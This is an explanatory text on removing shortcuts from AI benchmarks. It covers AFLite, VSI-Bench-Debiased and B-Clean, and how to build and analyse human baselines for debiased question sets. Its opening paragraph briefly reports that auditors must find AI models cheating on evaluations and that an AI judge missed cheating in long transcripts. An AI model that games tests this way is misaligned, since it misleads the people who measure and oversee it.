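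Auditors also have to find the cheating. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results. CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating and suggests using AI tools to cover more transcripts. But Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI judge missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a search for suspicious commands and a human review of the disputed cases.

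### AFLite, step by step

Makers who know what the shortcut is can write a rule to remove it. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, is meant for shortcuts that nobody has identified. Sakaguchi and colleagues developed it for WinoGrande, a large collection of Winograd-style questions by crowd workers. Each question is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it. Other workers checked the questions, which left about 53,000, and the filtering then went as follows:

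1. Train RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, including 1,000 for tuning, and discard those 6,000.
2. Run the trained model on the remaining 47,000 and save an embedding of each question, which is the list of numbers that represents it inside the model.
3. Pick 10,000 questions at random and train a linear classifier on their embeddings. Such a classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and chooses an answer according to the total. Use it to predict the answers to all the questions it did not train on. Do this 64 times, with a new random selection each time.
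4. Give every question a predictability score, which is its number of right predictions divided by its number of predictions.
5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least 0.75.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on what is left. Stop when fewer than 500 questions reach 0.75, or when fewer than 10,000 remain.

The embeddings stay the same throughout, so each round needs only some quick classifier training. In the first round, about 50 of the 64 classifiers predict the answer to any given question, because the others trained on it. A score of 0.75 means that about 38 of those predictions are right. When only 12,300 questions are left, about 12 classifiers predict each answer, so the scores are much coarser towards the end.

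Le Bras and colleagues explain why removing the top slice makes sense. For a set *S* of questions with predictability scores *p(i)*,

expected accuracy of the classifiers on unseen questions = (1 / |*S*|) × Σ *p(i)*

Ideally, the makers would find the subset of a given size for which this average is lowest. There are too many subsets to try, so AFLite repeatedly removes the questions that raise the average most and recalculates. Recalculating matters because classifiers trained on the remaining questions learn different patterns and make different predictions. On SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues compared AFLite with a simpler filter that used one model and one pass. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the simpler filter's set and 62.6% on an AFLite set of the same size. AFLite also used more classifiers, so the repeated passes may not explain the whole difference.

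#### What AFLite did to WinoGrande

AFLite kept 12,282 questions. To measure its effect, Sakaguchi and colleagues reduced each embedding to a single number. They compared how these numbers are distributed when the first option is right and when the second is right, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical. The divergence was 2.53 before filtering and 0.12 afterwards. Deleting questions at random left it at 2.51, so the smaller size of the dataset doesn't explain the drop. A filter based on word statistics lowered it only to 2.42.

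The word filter probably did so badly because the pattern was in how positive and negative words were paired, not in single words. In one pair of sentences that AFLite flagged, a monkey enjoys some balls and ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A model can answer both by matching the positive word with the toy he enjoys and the negative word with the toy he ignores, and the same trick works on sentences with completely different words.

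The fall to 0.12 is still weaker evidence than it looks, because Sakaguchi and colleagues measured it on the same embeddings that AFLite used to choose its deletions. In a more independent check, they trained models on only the blank and the words around it. BERT scored 51.9% and RoBERTa 50.0%, where chance is 50%. But crowd workers had already rejected questions whose answers were given away by nearby words, so these low scores may not be entirely due to AFLite either.

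Models also learned very little from the filtered questions. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test set after training on 40,938 questions, most of which AFLite had removed from the benchmark. When trained on only the 9,248 filtered training questions, it scored about as well as chance. The smaller number of questions doesn't explain the drop, since training on 10,234 questions from the larger set gave 74.7%. The removed questions therefore contained something that helps on the filtered test, which could be real commonsense knowledge or shortcuts that AFLite failed to remove from the test.

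AFLite had side effects too. It scores each question separately, so it often deleted only one question from a pair, and about a third of the remaining questions are now unpaired. On SNLI, it left many more questions with the answer "open" than with the answer "false". It also deleted questions that seem to be easy for good reasons. In one, the premise is that a man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand, and the hypothesis is that a man smiles. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that a filter based on a model's predictions may remove genuinely easy questions along with those that contain shortcuts.

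### VSI-Bench with half its questions gone

Brown and colleagues wrote a separate filter by hand for each type of question in VSI-Bench, the video benchmark with template-based questions about rooms. The filters use only statistics about the answers. Dishwashers, for example, average 90.4 cm in their longest dimension with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model can give a good answer without watching the video. The size filter removes questions where the object is close to the average for its category. Together, the filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. The remaining 2,362 make up VSI-Bench-Debiased.

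The main test used LLaVA-Video-7B after its training on 10,000 questions from the same templates:

| | All questions | Debiased set | Deleted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with video | 57.1 | 48.7 | 64 |
| Blind score | 44.7 | 32.0 | 55 |
| Difference | 12.4 | 16.7 | 9 |

The last column follows from the deletion formula above. The video added about 9 points on the deleted questions and nearly 17 on the remaining ones, so the filters mostly removed questions where the video helped less.

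As a control, Brown and colleagues also deleted 54% of the questions at random and repeated this ten times. Random removal left the difference at 12.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the rise to 16.7 is far too large to be due to chance. The difference rose even more for Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial questions about video, from 19.2 to 26.0, compared with 19.4 after random removal.

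The other five models changed much less, by −0.5 to +2.2 points. The two with large changes also started with the highest blind scores. This is roughly as expected if the filters removed patterns that only some models had learned, but it also means the size of the effect depends heavily on which model the makers use to check.

Shortcuts remain in the debiased set. Training on the template questions raised LLaVA-Video-7B's score with video by 17.4 points on this set and its blind score by 11.7. On the set before the deletions, the gains were 20.4 and 18.8 points.

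A fall in a model's score with video is hard to interpret without its blind scores. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that two models trained for spatial questions fell by only 6.3 points from VSI-Bench to the debiased set, one from 62.7 to 56.4 and the other from 63.3 to 57.0, and treats this as evidence of real spatial understanding. But LLaVA-Video-7B fell by 5.4 points before it had trained on any template questions. Recent general models vary widely on the debiased set, where *ReTAC* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 61.0 for GPT-5.5 and 48.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores are averages over eight task types, so they aren't directly comparable with Brown and colleagues' scores, which are averages over questions.

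#### Automated pruning

Brown and colleagues also tried an automated loop modelled on AFLite. It trains a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict answers from features of the question text. It then deletes the questions whose answers are most predictable and trains the forest again. Removing 54% of the questions this way, working within each question type, raised LLaVA-Video-7B's difference to between 14.1 and 14.7, compared with 12.2 to 12.4 when the same number were removed at random. The loop had roughly half the effect of the hand-written filters.

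A less careful version ranked all multiple-choice questions together and all numerical questions together, and removed 19.5% of the total. This had no measurable effect on the difference, which stayed at 12.4, compared with 12.2 after random removal. Yet the average predictability of the remaining questions fell steadily as the loop deleted more. A filter can therefore make the remaining questions less predictable without changing how much the tested model depends on the video.

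Pruning had no clear effect on MMMU, where training on the test questions had revealed few learnable patterns. Brown and colleagues removed the 100 questions, out of 900, on which that training most improved a text-only model's score. The difference between LLaVA-OneVision-7B's scores with and without images rose from 6.7 to 7.5. When they instead removed 100 questions at random, the difference ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 over 1,000 trials, so the increase could be due to chance. This is consistent with MMMU having few such patterns to remove. But the same model's difference also hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased, so LLaVA-OneVision-7B may be a poor model for detecting the effect.

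### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter kind of deletion for image benchmarks, called B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without images.
2. Delete each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the deleted ones, and delete whatever it can answer too.
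4. Test all the models on the remaining questions, with images.

They applied it to three benchmarks and three models, without the optional step. Each cell shows the score on the full benchmark and then on the cleaned one.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
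| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. The change on MMMU-Pro is more interesting because GPT-5.1 had led by eight points. The new order there is uncertain, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead of 1.1 points on 428 questions is only about five answers. On MedXpertQA-MM, the two models were close both before and after.

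B-Clean deletes many good questions because models sometimes guess right. If three models guess independently on five-option questions, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of them, so a benchmark with no shortcuts could lose about half its questions. MicroVQA lost 77%, which is more than luck alone would explain, but luck could account for a large part of the deletions.

The deletions also change what a low score means. All three models got every remaining question wrong without the image. A model that ignores the image and repeats its earlier answers will now score zero, while one that guesses afresh will score about 20% on a five-option test. The MicroVQA scores of 15 to 23% are close to that chance level. They suggest that the models got very little from the images on these 240 questions, but not that they can't read microscope images, since some of the deleted questions may have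 required the image and been removed only because a model guessed correctly.

Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are valid only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. A new model would have an unfair advantage because the questions it can answer blind have not been deleted. To add it to the comparison, the procedure has to be run again, which leaves fewer questions and changes every model's score.

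### Checks before release

The random-removal control takes little extra work because the benchmark's makers can usually reuse the answers they already have. They randomly delete as many questions as the filter removed, repeat this many times, and report the average score and the spread. The control works best when the random deletions also match the number of questions the filter removed from each question type, so that they differ from the filter only in which questions of each type they remove. If models also train on the benchmark, the makers need to retrain them on a random subset, as Le Bras and colleagues did, because a smaller training set can lower scores by itself. The control can't show whether the filter removed shortcuts or only easy questions.

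Repeating the partial-input test after the deletions is worthwhile because deleting questions changes the answer frequencies and can create new shortcuts. For example, if a filter deletes most of the counting questions with the answer "2", "3" may become the best guess. Brown and colleagues recommend repeating their Test-set Stress-Test on any refined version of a benchmark, but they did not repeat it on VSI-Bench-Debiased.

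The repeat should use a different model from the one used for the filter. Brown and colleagues compared the 200 VSI-Bench questions that a language model would remove first with the 1,000 that the random forest would remove first. Only 68 questions appeared in both groups, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The two methods ranked questions by somewhat different scores, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, the list of questions with shortcuts clearly depends on the model used to find them, and a set with no shortcuts detected by one model may still contain shortcuts that another can use.

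Questions that share a source should stay in the same fold in these tests. Knowing from one question that the sofa appears before the lamp helps answer other questions about the order of objects in that room. On VSI-Bench, the random forest scored 43.0% with random folds and 38.8% when all questions about a room stayed together. A simple rule based on the most frequent answers scores 34.0%, so nearly half of the forest's lead over that rule with random folds came from shared rooms. With random folds, a filter may delete a question only because the benchmark has others about the same room.

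The makers should also publish how many questions of each type they removed. VSI-Bench-Debiased lost 86% of its medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. This raised the share of easy questions among the direction questions from 22% to 55%, so a model's average on direction could rise even if its answers stayed the same. Brown and colleagues therefore present the set as a separate benchmark, not a replacement for VSI-Bench. Reporting scores for each type avoids most of this problem, as does removing the same fraction of every type, which the automated loop did in the run that reached 14.1.

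Wrong labels are harder to deal with, because deleting questions can increase their share. A filter that removes predictable questions will often keep the mislabelled ones, since a pattern that leads to the true answer doesn't lead to the wrong label. If 5% of VSI-Bench's labels were wrong and the filters had deleted none of those questions, 11% of the labels in the debiased set would be wrong. But when Le Bras and colleagues deliberately reversed some labels in an artificial dataset, AFLite removed most of the affected items.

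*ReVSI* (2026) found label errors in VSI-Bench that deleting predictable questions could not have corrected. VSI-Bench takes its answers from 3D scans of rooms, not from the videos themselves. A manual check of its questions about counts, object sizes and room sizes found missing objects and physically implausible heights for doors and windows. *ReVSI* relabelled 381 rooms by hand and wrote new questions, with more varied answers to the counting questions, where always answering "2" had scored 62%. On the rebuilt benchmark, the open-source models it tested lost up to 40% of their accuracy, while commercial models scored about the same as before or higher.

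The team also checked whether models could see what they were asked about. VSI-Bench's answers are based on the whole video, often thousands of frames, but many models receive only 16 to 64 frames, and sometimes none of these shows the relevant object. *ReVSI* therefore has separate question sets for 16, 32, 64 and all frames.

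## Testing people on the debiased questions

If people also score lower on a debiased set, the loss of shortcuts may not fully explain a model's lower score. A debiased set therefore needs its own human baseline, and the mirrored ARCT questions never had one.

Many published human baselines are too weak for a before-and-after comparison. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) draws on measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation to recommend how to design, carry out and report a human baseline. It turns these recommendations into a checklist, applies it to 115 published baselines, and concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. According to its plain-language summary, many studies test too few people, and many give people and models what are really different tasks. Both faults do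 more damage in a before-and-after comparison, because it depends on the difference between two human scores.

### Choosing the people

Whom to test depends on the claim the score is meant to support. For general claims about human ability, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. This is meant to cover a wide range of people while including knowledge that usually comes from formal education.

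A sample of the general public would be a poor choice for a benchmark of microscope images. Most people would guess on both the original and the debiased questions, so their score would stay near chance even if debiasing had made the questions much harder. For a before-and-after comparison, the group has to score well above chance on the original set, and preferably somewhat below 100%.

Crowd workers are the easiest people to recruit in large numbers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) collected answers from 424 of them through the recruitment site Prolific. These workers came from a pool experienced in testing AI models, so they may be better at benchmark questions than most people.

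Claims about expert work require testing experts, who are scarcer and cost more than non-experts. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience and checked their résumés for laboratory and programming experience. *SciPredict* (2026), which asks for predictions of experimental results, matched each expert to questions in their own subfield, so a chemist's guesses about biology would not count as expert answers.

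People in training are a useful group between laypeople and experts. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) used 300 senior medical students who had all completed their psychiatry course. Their similar training makes the score easy to interpret, though it is weak evidence of how psychiatrists would perform.

If a study includes several groups, it should report them separately, because a mixed average like ARCT's 79.8% is hard to interpret. *AwarenessBench* (2026) avoids this by testing high-school students, PhD students and engineers as three groups of 12. But with 12 people per group, the study can detect only large differences. If people within each group differ by a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two group averages is uncertain by about ±8 points.

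The people who made or checked the questions should not take part in the human baseline. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) excludes the research team because its members may have fixed ideas about how to do the task. They may also know which cue was removed from a debiased set. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark about when to depart from rules at work, also kept its baseline workers separate from the three people who had validated the questions. Validators' answers often decide which questions stay in a benchmark, and this selection alone can raise the human score.

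### Giving people and models the same test

Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the model. In *GAIN*, the workers got the same instructions as the models. The only difference was that the workers clicked a button while the models wrote structured text, which is probably harmless.

Other changes of format can matter more. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) had 117 people answer questions from nine existing benchmarks. Participants rated every option on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of choosing one, which suited the study's aim of measuring degrees of judgment and doubt. They agreed with the benchmarks' answer keys 69.7% of the time on average, but that figure depends on how the researchers converted ratings into answers and isn't directly comparable with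 a model's ordinary multiple-choice score.

People and models should also get the same evidence. A person who watches a whole VSI-Bench video sees more than a model that gets 16 to 64 frames, which may explain some of the human lead. Researchers can show people the same frames, or limit the comparison to models that receive the full video.

People can't set aside what they already know, so giving them and models identical materials doesn't put them in the same position. Cowley and colleagues dealt with this in a study of learning a new category from one example. They used computer-generated nonsense objects, which nobody could recognise from daily life, and labelled the categories with letters so that the names carried no meaning. They also showed blurred reminders of earlier pictures to avoid testing memory. On hard questions, whether people or a simple image classifier did better depended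 on how many examples the category had, which an average over all the questions would have hidden. The classifier beat people by 79.6% to 71.9% on categories with five examples, but people led by 70.4% to 36.7% on the category with one.

#### Tools and AI assistance

Researchers need to decide which tools people may use, and hidden AI use is a particular problem for debiased sets. If crowd workers copy answers from a chatbot, the "human" score will reflect the chatbot's use of shortcuts. That score may then fall after debiasing along with the model's, and the questions will seem to have become harder for people.

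*ABC-Bench* banned AI assistance and checked for it by reviewing screenshots from the hiring platform and comparing people's submissions with AI-written ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* let participants use the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so its baseline measures how people score with AI available, not how they would score without it.

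Researchers can also allow a tool for only part of the task. *TasteVal* (2026) tests judgment in choosing and interpreting experiments. Its human experts had the same AI coding assistant, computing budget and time as the models, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This keeps differences in coding skill from dominating the comparison.

#### Attempts, practice and feedback

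If each person answers once, the fair comparison is with a model's average over several runs. *ABC-Bench* ran each model ten times on each task and reported the mean. BERT's 77% on ARCT was its best run. Comparing a model's best run with people's single attempts gives the model an advantage.

Repeated attempts by people are harder to interpret. In *SciPredict*, experts answered questions without help, then answered them again after reading background material. The two rounds were meant to match two conditions used for the models. An improvement in the second round could come from the material or from thinking about the question again. Giving the material to a random half of the experts on their first attempt would separate the two explanations.

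Practice helps people who would otherwise lose points by misunderstanding the task, but feedback during practice can teach them shortcuts. After seeing a few dozen counting questions from VSI-Bench with answers, many people would notice that "2" is usually right. For a before-and-after study, it is safer to use separate practice questions without the known cues, and to give no feedback once the test begins.

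### Pay, attention checks and time limits

Crowd workers usually earn a fixed amount per task, so they earn more per hour by answering faster. Cowley and colleagues timed the task in a pilot, then set a payment worth roughly $15 an hour. *ABC-Bench* paid $200 for each finished task, with a five-hour limit. Fair pay doesn't guarantee effort, so most online studies also include attention checks.

The type of check affects who gets excluded. *GAIN* included dummy scenarios that told workers which action to select, and dropped everyone who failed them. Following such an instruction takes attention but almost no skill. Cowley and colleagues also describe "gold standard" questions, which are real questions with a clear answer. These can detect careless workers, but removing everyone who gets one wrong may remove some who tried and failed, which raises the average. In a shortcut study, a gold question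 with a strong cue could even favour people who use the cue. Researchers should therefore fix the exclusion rule before they see any scores, and drop an excluded person's answers from both the original and debiased sets.

If debiased questions take longer to read or solve than the originals, a tight time limit will lower people's scores on them more and create a misleading drop. Very long sessions, however, make people tired. *AwarenessBench* allowed up to about five hours and recommended a break every 60 to 90 minutes. If researchers set a generous limit and record how long each answer took, they can check whether people ran out of time or started to rush.

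*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, covers most of these details. Under the standard, a model report should give the number of people tested, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. If the human summary score is neither the mean nor the measure used for the model, the report should also justify that choice.

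### The average person, the majority vote and the best person

The same answers can produce several human baselines. Suppose that three people answer ten questions:

| | Questions answered wrongly | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1, 2 | 80% |
| Person B | 1, 3, 4 | 70% |
| Person C | 1, 5, 6, 7 | 60% |
| Average person | | 70% |
| Best person | | 80% |
| Majority vote | 1 | 90% |

A model that scores 85% beats the three people's average and the best individual score, but not their majority vote. The vote does well because the three people mostly miss different questions, so two right answers usually outvote a wrong one. If B had missed questions 1, 2 and 3, and C had missed 1, 2, 3 and 4, their individual scores would be unchanged, but the majority vote would score only 70%.

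The average supports a claim about a typical member of the tested group, and calculating it doesn't require everyone to answer every question. In the psychiatry study, each of the 1,737 questions went to six randomly assigned students, and the baseline is the share who answered correctly, averaged over the questions.

A majority-vote score measures how well a panel does when its members answer separately and then vote. The vote also helps check the answer key, because a question that most qualified people get "wrong" may have a bad label. In Ying and colleagues' study, participants rated the statement "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as fairly supportive, with an average of 69.4 out of 100, but the benchmark's answer is "unsupportive". Adding more voters would just make the majority more likely to disagree with the key.

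Majority voting is a bad way to measure how much human accuracy falls after debiasing, because it can hide much of the fall. If five people each have an independent 90% chance of getting a two-option question right, the majority is right 99% of the time. If debiasing lowers each person's chance to 80%, the majority is still right 94% of the time. Individual accuracy has fallen by ten points, but the majority's accuracy has fallen by only five. If the accuracy of the model's single answers also fell by ten points, comparing it with the majority's would wrongly suggest that debiasing affected the model more than people.

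The best person's score supports a claim about the top of human performance, but it depends partly on luck. If 30 people all have a true ability of 70% and each answers 20 questions, the highest score will average about 89%. One remedy is to choose the best person on half of the questions and report their score on the other half. Burnell and colleagues instead suggest reporting what percentage of the sample the model outperforms. They note that comparing the model with the highest human score would be a stronger test, but that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to measure.

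*TasteVal* sets an even higher baseline by taking the best attempt on each task from at least two experts. This combined baseline can exceed every individual expert's score, and it tends to rise as more people attempt each task. It is a reasonable target for claiming that a model does better than any of the experts who tried, but not for comparing a model with a typical expert.

### Three recent human studies

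Three studies differed widely in how many people they tested and on what tasks. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) tested 30 adults on generated spatial puzzles. They had to work out which face of a folded cube is opposite another, count the cubes in a tower, including hidden ones, and count connected regions in a grid. *Seek-and-Solve* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six undergraduates on DailyClue, which consists of questions about everyday photos. *EGOPASS-BENCH* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two people on videos from smart glasses, with questions about movement and which objects might get in the wearer's way.

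| | StateSight | Seek-and-Solve | EgoPass-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 6 | 2 |
| Questions with human answers | 60 | 200 of 666 | All 2,201 |
| Answers per person | 60 | 100 | 2,201 |
| Total answers | 1,800 | 600 | 4,402 |
| Help for people | Zooming, no time limit | Limited text search for facts | Practice on 144 other questions |
| Human score | 80.8%, 68.8% and 64.3% on the three tasks | 45.5% | 85.8% on multiple choice |
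| Best model's score | 59.3%, 33.3% and 28.3% (GPT-5.5) | 56.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 65.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |

*StateSight* tested the most people, but its conditions favoured them over the models. They had unlimited time and could enlarge the images, although they couldn't make sketches. GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning off and low image detail, and the other model, Claude Sonnet 5, ran without extended thinking. People scored 21 to 36 points higher than GPT-5.5 in these settings, but the gap may be smaller with reasoning on.

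In *StateSight*, people also answered fewer questions than the models did, 20 per task compared with 300, so Lin presents the gaps between them as descriptive. But Lin used the models' answers to the 60 human-tested questions in a separate analysis, and should have been able to calculate a gap on those questions alone.

In *Seek-and-Solve*, the undergraduates could search the web for facts, such as the location of a landmark they had recognised, but could not use a language model or search by image. Each answered two sets of 50 questions, so that three people covered each of the benchmark's four domains. Their scores ranged from 19.3% on identifying where a photo was taken to 70.7% on spatial relationships, so an overall human score depends heavily on the mix of domains.

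The published human score of 45.5% gives the four domains equal weight, while the models' overall scores give every question equal weight. Weighting the human score by the number of questions in each domain lowers it to about 43.5% and increases Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead from 11.4 points to 13.4. If both scores weight the domains equally, the lead is 12.8 points. The model stays ahead in every case, but the error from mismatched weighting could be as large as the drop in human scores that a debiasing study is meant to measure.

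*Seek-and-Solve* also tested people after a kind of adversarial filtering. It discarded every question that three chosen models all answered correctly, then tested people on a sample of the rest. It has no human score for the discarded questions, so the 45.5% shows that the remaining questions are hard for these undergraduates, but not whether the filter made the benchmark harder for them.

*EgoPass-Bench* matches the questions given to people and models most closely, because its two human participants answered the entire benchmark. Neither had helped with filming or setting the answers. Before the test, they practised on separate clips and discussed the criteria for a right answer, while the models got only the task's instructions and evidence. The human score is therefore a better measure of what people can do once they understand the criteria than of what they would do on first seeing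 the task. Two people are also too few to represent any larger group.

### How precise a human score is

For *n* independent answers with a true accuracy of *p*, the approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is ±5.9 points with 100 answers and ±1.9 points with 1,000. To halve the margin, a study needs four times as many answers. The difference between two separate human scores is less certain than either score. With 100 independent answers on each set of questions, the margin of error for the drop in human accuracy is about ±8 points, so a study could easily miss a real drop of five points.

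These figures are too optimistic when the answers are related. Someone who is good at the task will tend to get many questions right, so their hundredth answer adds less information about people in general than the first answer from someone new. If each person gives *m* answers, and ρ is the correlation between whether two answers from the same person are right, the effective number of answers is roughly

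*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If ρ = 0.05 and accuracy is 90%, people's true scores have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. A thousand answers from 100 people, ten each, give about as much precision as 690 independent answers, with a margin of ±2.2 points. A thousand answers from ten people, 100 each, give about as much as 170, with a margin of ±4.5 points.

Cowley and colleagues' results show how narrow an interval can look when a study has many answers. They collected 50 responses to each of 200 trials, each with six objects to classify, for about 60,000 classifications from 134 people. For easy questions about familiar categories, they report 94.6% accuracy with an interval from 94.3 to 94.8, about as narrow as if all the answers were independent. But if people's true scores have a standard deviation of only five points, that variation alone would make the average of a new group of 134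 people uncertain by about ±0.8 points.

Answers about the same image or video are also related, because a blurred photo, for example, can make several questions difficult at once. Wang and colleagues accounted for this by resampling the clips at random 10,000 times, keeping clips from the same recording and all their questions together, and recalculating the scores each time. The spread of these scores gives the margin of error.

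Grouping related questions widened the margin considerably on the questions that asked people and models to find the relevant objects themselves. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.7% on these. If its 573 scores were independent, the margin would be at most ±4.1 points, but the grouped calculation gives ±6.7. On the multiple-choice questions, grouping hardly changed the human margin, which is ±1.4 points instead of about ±1.2. Researchers can't easily predict how much grouping will matter, so they should keep related questions together when they calculate margins.

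Wang and colleagues kept the same two people in every resample, so, as they point out, their margins describe how these two would do on other clips, not how other people would do. The participants scored 85.0% and 86.6% on multiple choice, and 77.4% and 81.5% on finding the objects. Treating the two as a random sample and using the usual correction for very small samples gives margins of about ±10 points for the first average and ±26 for the second. The second margin is larger than the 23.65-point human lead over GPT-6 Astra. It seems unlikely that most people would do as badly as the model, but two scores are too few to estimate how much people vary.

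Lin did the reverse, calculating the human margins from the 30 people's individual scores. These margins reflect variation between people but not the choice of puzzles, which matters because each task had only 20 and they varied a lot in difficulty. Of the 60 puzzles, 19 were solved by at least 80% of people and 22 by fewer than 70%. A different set of 20 puzzles could have given a noticeably different human score, however many people answered them.

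The sources of error that matter depend on the claim. If people and models answer every question in a benchmark and the claim is only about those questions, the choice of questions adds no sampling error. If the claim is about the ability in general, both the people and the questions are samples, and the margin of error should account for both.

### Testing the original and debiased questions together

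The best way to measure how far human scores fall on debiased questions is to recruit one group of people and give each person some original and some debiased questions in random order, without saying which are which. Comparing scores from separate studies is risky because the participants may differ. If ARCT's trained participants had answered the original questions and a general sample had answered the mirrored ones, the human score could have fallen by eleven points even if the two sets were equally difficult.

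Mixing the questions also keeps their order from affecting the comparison. People who see all the original questions first may do better on the debiased ones from practice or worse from fatigue. Hiding the labels matters because people who know a set is "debiased" might take more care or distrust obvious answers. *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark about the intentions behind small actions in video, used similar precautions for a different purpose. Its three expert raters each saw the same 320 items in a different random order, without the source labels or correct answers.

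Testing the same people on both sets also gives a more precise result, because a strong participant raises both scores and so has less effect on the difference between them. Suppose 50 people provide 1,000 answers, accuracy is about 90%, and people differ as in the earlier example. If 25 people answer 20 original questions each and the other 25 answer 20 debiased ones, the margin of error on the drop in human accuracy is about ±5.2 points. If all 50 answer ten of each, the margin is about ±3.6 points, assuming that debiasing affects everyone about equally. Neither margin includes the extra error from choosing the questions.

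The details depend on how the makers removed the shortcuts. When they only deleted questions, as with VSI-Bench-Debiased, the surviving questions are already part of the original benchmark. People can answer a mixed sample of deleted and surviving questions, and the researchers can calculate both human scores from it. If the sample doesn't have the same proportions as the benchmark, they need to weight the answers. For VSI-Bench, where the filters deleted 54% of the questions,

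original human score = 0.54 × score on deleted questions + 0.46 × score on surviving questions

No participant should see both versions of a rewritten or paired question. A person who has just decided that Google is not a harmful monopoly because other search engines don't redirect to it will probably recognise the mirrored question, and may notice that the answer has switched. Researchers can avoid this by making two lists. The first has half of the questions in their original version and the other half in their debiased version, and the second has the reverse. Half of the participants get each list, so everyone answers both kinds of question and both versions of every question get tested.

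## Human scores that are filtered, reused or estimated

Testing new people on both the original and the debiased questions takes time and money, so many published human scores are produced in cheaper ways. Some benchmark makers test people only on questions that other people have already answered correctly. Others calculate a score from labels collected while building the dataset, or estimate it from a study of an earlier version. All three methods can hide how much harder the debiased questions are for people.

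### WinoGrande's 94%

Sakaguchi and colleagues report that people score 94.0% on WinoGrande, compared with 79.1% for RoBERTa. Before they ran AFLite, three crowd workers had checked each of about 77,000 questions. A question stayed only if at least two workers chose the right answer, if they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and if the words around the blank did not give the answer away. About 68% passed.

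Some invented numbers show what such a check does to a human score. Suppose that 80% of questions are clear, so that a person gets them right 95% of the time, and 20% are ambiguous, with 60% right. People then average 88%. If each person has a chance *p* of being right, most of three are right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

The probability that at least two of three checkers answer correctly is 99.3% for a clear question and 64.8% for an ambiguous one. Keeping only the questions that pass this check therefore lowers the ambiguous share from 20% to 14%.

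| Whose answers | All questions | Questions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One new person | 88.0% | 90.1% |
| The checkers, averaged | 88.0% | 93.0% |
| Majority vote of three new people | 92.4% | 94.4% |
| Majority vote of the checkers | 92.4% | 100% |

The 90.1% score is accurate for the questions that passed, but too high for the full set originally written. The checkers' 93.0% is too high even for the questions that passed. Some ambiguous questions passed because two or three checkers happened to pick the right option, and those lucky answers raise the checkers' score but not the score of new people.

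WinoGrande's 94.0% is a majority vote of three workers. It can't come from the checkers' own votes, which would give 100%, so the votes must be new, although Sakaguchi and colleagues don't say whether the workers were. (Its closeness to the 94.4% in the table is a coincidence. The invented check removes 8% of questions and the real one removed 32%, partly for other reasons.)

The majority vote probably affects the human score more than the selection does. If the questions are about equally hard and workers make mistakes independently, the average worker needs to score only about 85% for the majority vote to reach 94.0%. RoBERTa would then be about 6 points behind the average worker instead of 15. Sakaguchi and colleagues also give no human score for the questions that AFLite removed, so readers can't tell from the 94.0% whether AFLite made the benchmark harder for people.

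There is a good reason to select questions this way. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists the conditions for a proper Winograd question, and one is that people must understand it easily. A question that most readers get wrong is badly written, and keeping it would penalise models for the writer's mistake. But when questions are kept only if people answer them well, a high human score is weak evidence that people are good at the task.

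The result of the check also depends on who does it. One of the original Winograd questions is about who is hurt or ungrateful after Bob pays for Charlie's college education. Kocijan and colleagues note that this question might not work well where college is nearly free. Checkers from one country could approve such a question, and a baseline group from the same country would then find it easy too.

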